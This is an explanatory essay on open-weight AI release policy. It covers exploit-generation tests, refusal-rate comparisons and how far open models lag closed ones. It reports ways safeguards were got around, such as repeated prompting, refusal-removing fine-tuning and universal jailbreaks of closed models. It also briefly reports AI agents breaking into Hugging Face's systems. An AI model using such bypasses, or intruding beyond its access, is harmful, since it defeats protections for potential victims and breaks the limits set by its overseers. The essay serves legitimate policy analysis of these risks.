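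The best recent evidence on misuse comes from experiments. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update, so attackers can use it to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to develop. The test did not measure how many criminals are doing this. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its owner could refuse the request or ban the account.

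Open models can also make attacks cheaper. When AISI tested models on simulated company networks, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far into the network.

Safeguards in open models vary widely. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. Mistral reports that its Large 4 model, published in October 2026, refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, compared with 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GLM's two results may differ because Mistral tested a newer version or because it used prompts from public benchmarks, while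 SaferAI set its own tasks.

A high refusal rate mostly stops people who use the model without modifying it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused, AISI got around it by asking a few more times. Anyone with more skill can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that honest users can accidentally weaken safeguards when they fine-tune a model for another purpose, and that standard tests often miss this.

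Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reported that Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This raises p, because a criminal who can jailbreak a closed model gains less from an open one. But xAI and Google can fix their models for everyone, whereas a developer of open weights can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

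### How far behind open models are

The gap between the best open and closed models is useful evidence about p. If open models usually catch up within six months, publishing a leading model today may bring most of the harm forward by about six months. If they are ten years behind, nearly all the harm is new.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind the leading model, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

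AISI mainly tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, the model performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer tests of that kind.

| What the test measured | Period | How far open models were behind | Source |
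|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Understanding furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures don't show a clear trend, because the two organisations use different tests. They may also understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that companies don't always release their strongest closed models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them more for the public ones.

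Amazon (2026) published figures that fit this explanation when it released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Ergo scored 74.2% and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. On private programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4% and Opus scored 85.3%. Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both on the public test but scored only 58.6% on the private one. Amazon benefits from a test that puts Ergo ahead of other open models, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate Opus's lead. However, Ergo beat GPT-5.5, a closed model from April, on the same private tasks.

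The average gap may also be a poor predictor of how long open models will take to match the next big jump. AISI saw some of its largest ever increases in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its results don't predict when open models will match them. Defenders with access to the closed models have until then to find and fix flaws, but publishing a model as strong as Mythos would have ended that period immediately.

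### When should a developer publish?

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered the year before. The agency judged models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

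The weakness of this approach is that the evidence may arrive after the weights have spread widely. The agency's answer was to monitor warning signs so that the government could act before the risk became serious. Officials have a chance to do this because they can see a dangerous ability in a closed model several months before it appears in an open one. But they still need to test open models to know when the ability appears there, and the current US review reportedly excludes open models.

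AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for publishing even the strongest models by default. It warns that if open models always lag behind closed ones, everyone who needs the best AI will have to rent it from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". It therefore argues that governments should restrict a model only when they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce with less burdensome measures.

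The essay accepts that nobody can withdraw a published model, but argues that others besides developers can prevent harm. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix flaws, and laboratories that make DNA to order can check their customers. It also suggests that governments could require outside tests before release and a written explanation of the decision.

This reply is stronger for biology than for hacking. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, while a hacker may need only a computer and a victim who hasn't installed an update. The essay also said, in August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The results for Mythos Preview and GLM 5.3 make it hard to say the same about hacking now. But the warning about dependence looks more convincing after the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off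 its best models for 18 days.

Özcan and colleagues prefer to make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Government safety institutes would agree on tests and danger thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. Developers could publish most models as they do now. If a model crossed a threshold but was valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to patients' data. Other researchers could experiment with it in a controlled environment without receiving the weights.

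LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta started giving it to approved researchers, so verified downloads are the weakest part of this plan. Özcan and colleagues would require recipients to meet security standards, which would reduce the risk but leave many copies to protect, a problem the controlled environment avoids. They also admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

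A careful developer also achieves little if another company publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's R1 was free to download and scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, although those benchmarks didn't measure that danger. They propose that countries agree on common standards. This would need China's support, but a Stanford researcher cited by The Next Web says Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on hacking or biological weapons.

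People who favour closed release by default want developers to show that a model is safe before they publish it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't replace its computer systems that quickly. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagrees. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and he argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more.

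Both descriptions can be true of different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a model during an emergency, and a small hospital probably doesn't. Delangue's example also points to the main weakness of closed release, which is that honest defenders depend on companies that may refuse their requests. Supporters of closed release can answer that trusted-access programmes give vetted defenders the strongest models early, and that developers can publish later, once people have fixed the worst flaws. This is a good answer for an approved power company, but it does less for an independent researcher whom no programme accepts, or for a country that doesn't want a foreign company or government to control its access.

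On current evidence, the case for waiting to publish a model is strongest when it has a dangerous ability that no open model has yet. Publishing is much easier to justify when the model only matches what people can already download.

### Publishing some models and keeping others

Many developers publish some models and keep others closed. In August 2025 OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because the open models were less capable than its closed ones. In the decision model, a weaker AI model usually has a smaller L and a higher p, because similar models are already available. It also has a smaller B, because people with the hardest problems still need the closed model.

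Amazon lets businesses download its own open model, Ergo, and also sells access to other companies' closed models, including Anthropic's. Amazon says its customers want to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. Matt Wood, the AI chief of its cloud division, also sees a gap in the market for a capable open model from a trusted American company, according to *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026).

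As Fried points out, Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money by running it. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, so a downloaded copy needs a lot of hardware, and Amazon developed the model alongside its own chips. Many customers will probably pay Amazon to run it, so Amazon loses less by publishing it than a company that earns most of its money from access to its own models would. Customers may lose some quality or flexibility, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) mentions trade-offs in performance and the licence.

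Mistral opened its flagship model, Large 4, to the public through an API on October 6, 2026, and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and governments before releasing the weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. During those weeks, Mistral could still have decided to withhold the weights.

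Mistral says it wants to give organisations "the power to own, customize, and control their AI", and presents the model as a foundation for European independence in AI. Franzen reports that Mistral also argues that security teams need a model they control, because a closed provider may change its rules without warning or refuse a legitimate request to test a company's defences.

*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the weights were available by the end of October, after three weeks of further training that improved the model's coding and cyber defence scores. On one test of computer tasks, its score rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested the model on the first day therefore tested a weaker version than the one Mistral published. A developer that wants outside tests to inform its decision on release should finish training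 first, or at least give testers time with the final version.

Alibaba has changed its approach to releasing model weights several times. It kept Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.7-Max closed while publishing smaller Qwen3.6 models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. In August 2026 it launched a stronger flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, and said it would publish the weights the following week. At about the same time, the Shanghai company MiniMax announced that it would publish a new model. Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that the two companies aim to reduce costs and remove barriers for developers and users.

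Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November with closed weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It emphasised the model's safety, saying it had removed training data meant to improve attack skills and kept data for defensive work. These steps don't explain why Alibaba withheld the weights, since they would make an open release safer too. Money is a plausible reason, given the earlier plan to charge large users, but that is a guess.

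Other Chinese developers still publish very strong models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. If they followed Alibaba and stopped publishing their best models, the gap would probably widen, and an American company could no longer assume that an equally good model would soon be free to download anyway.
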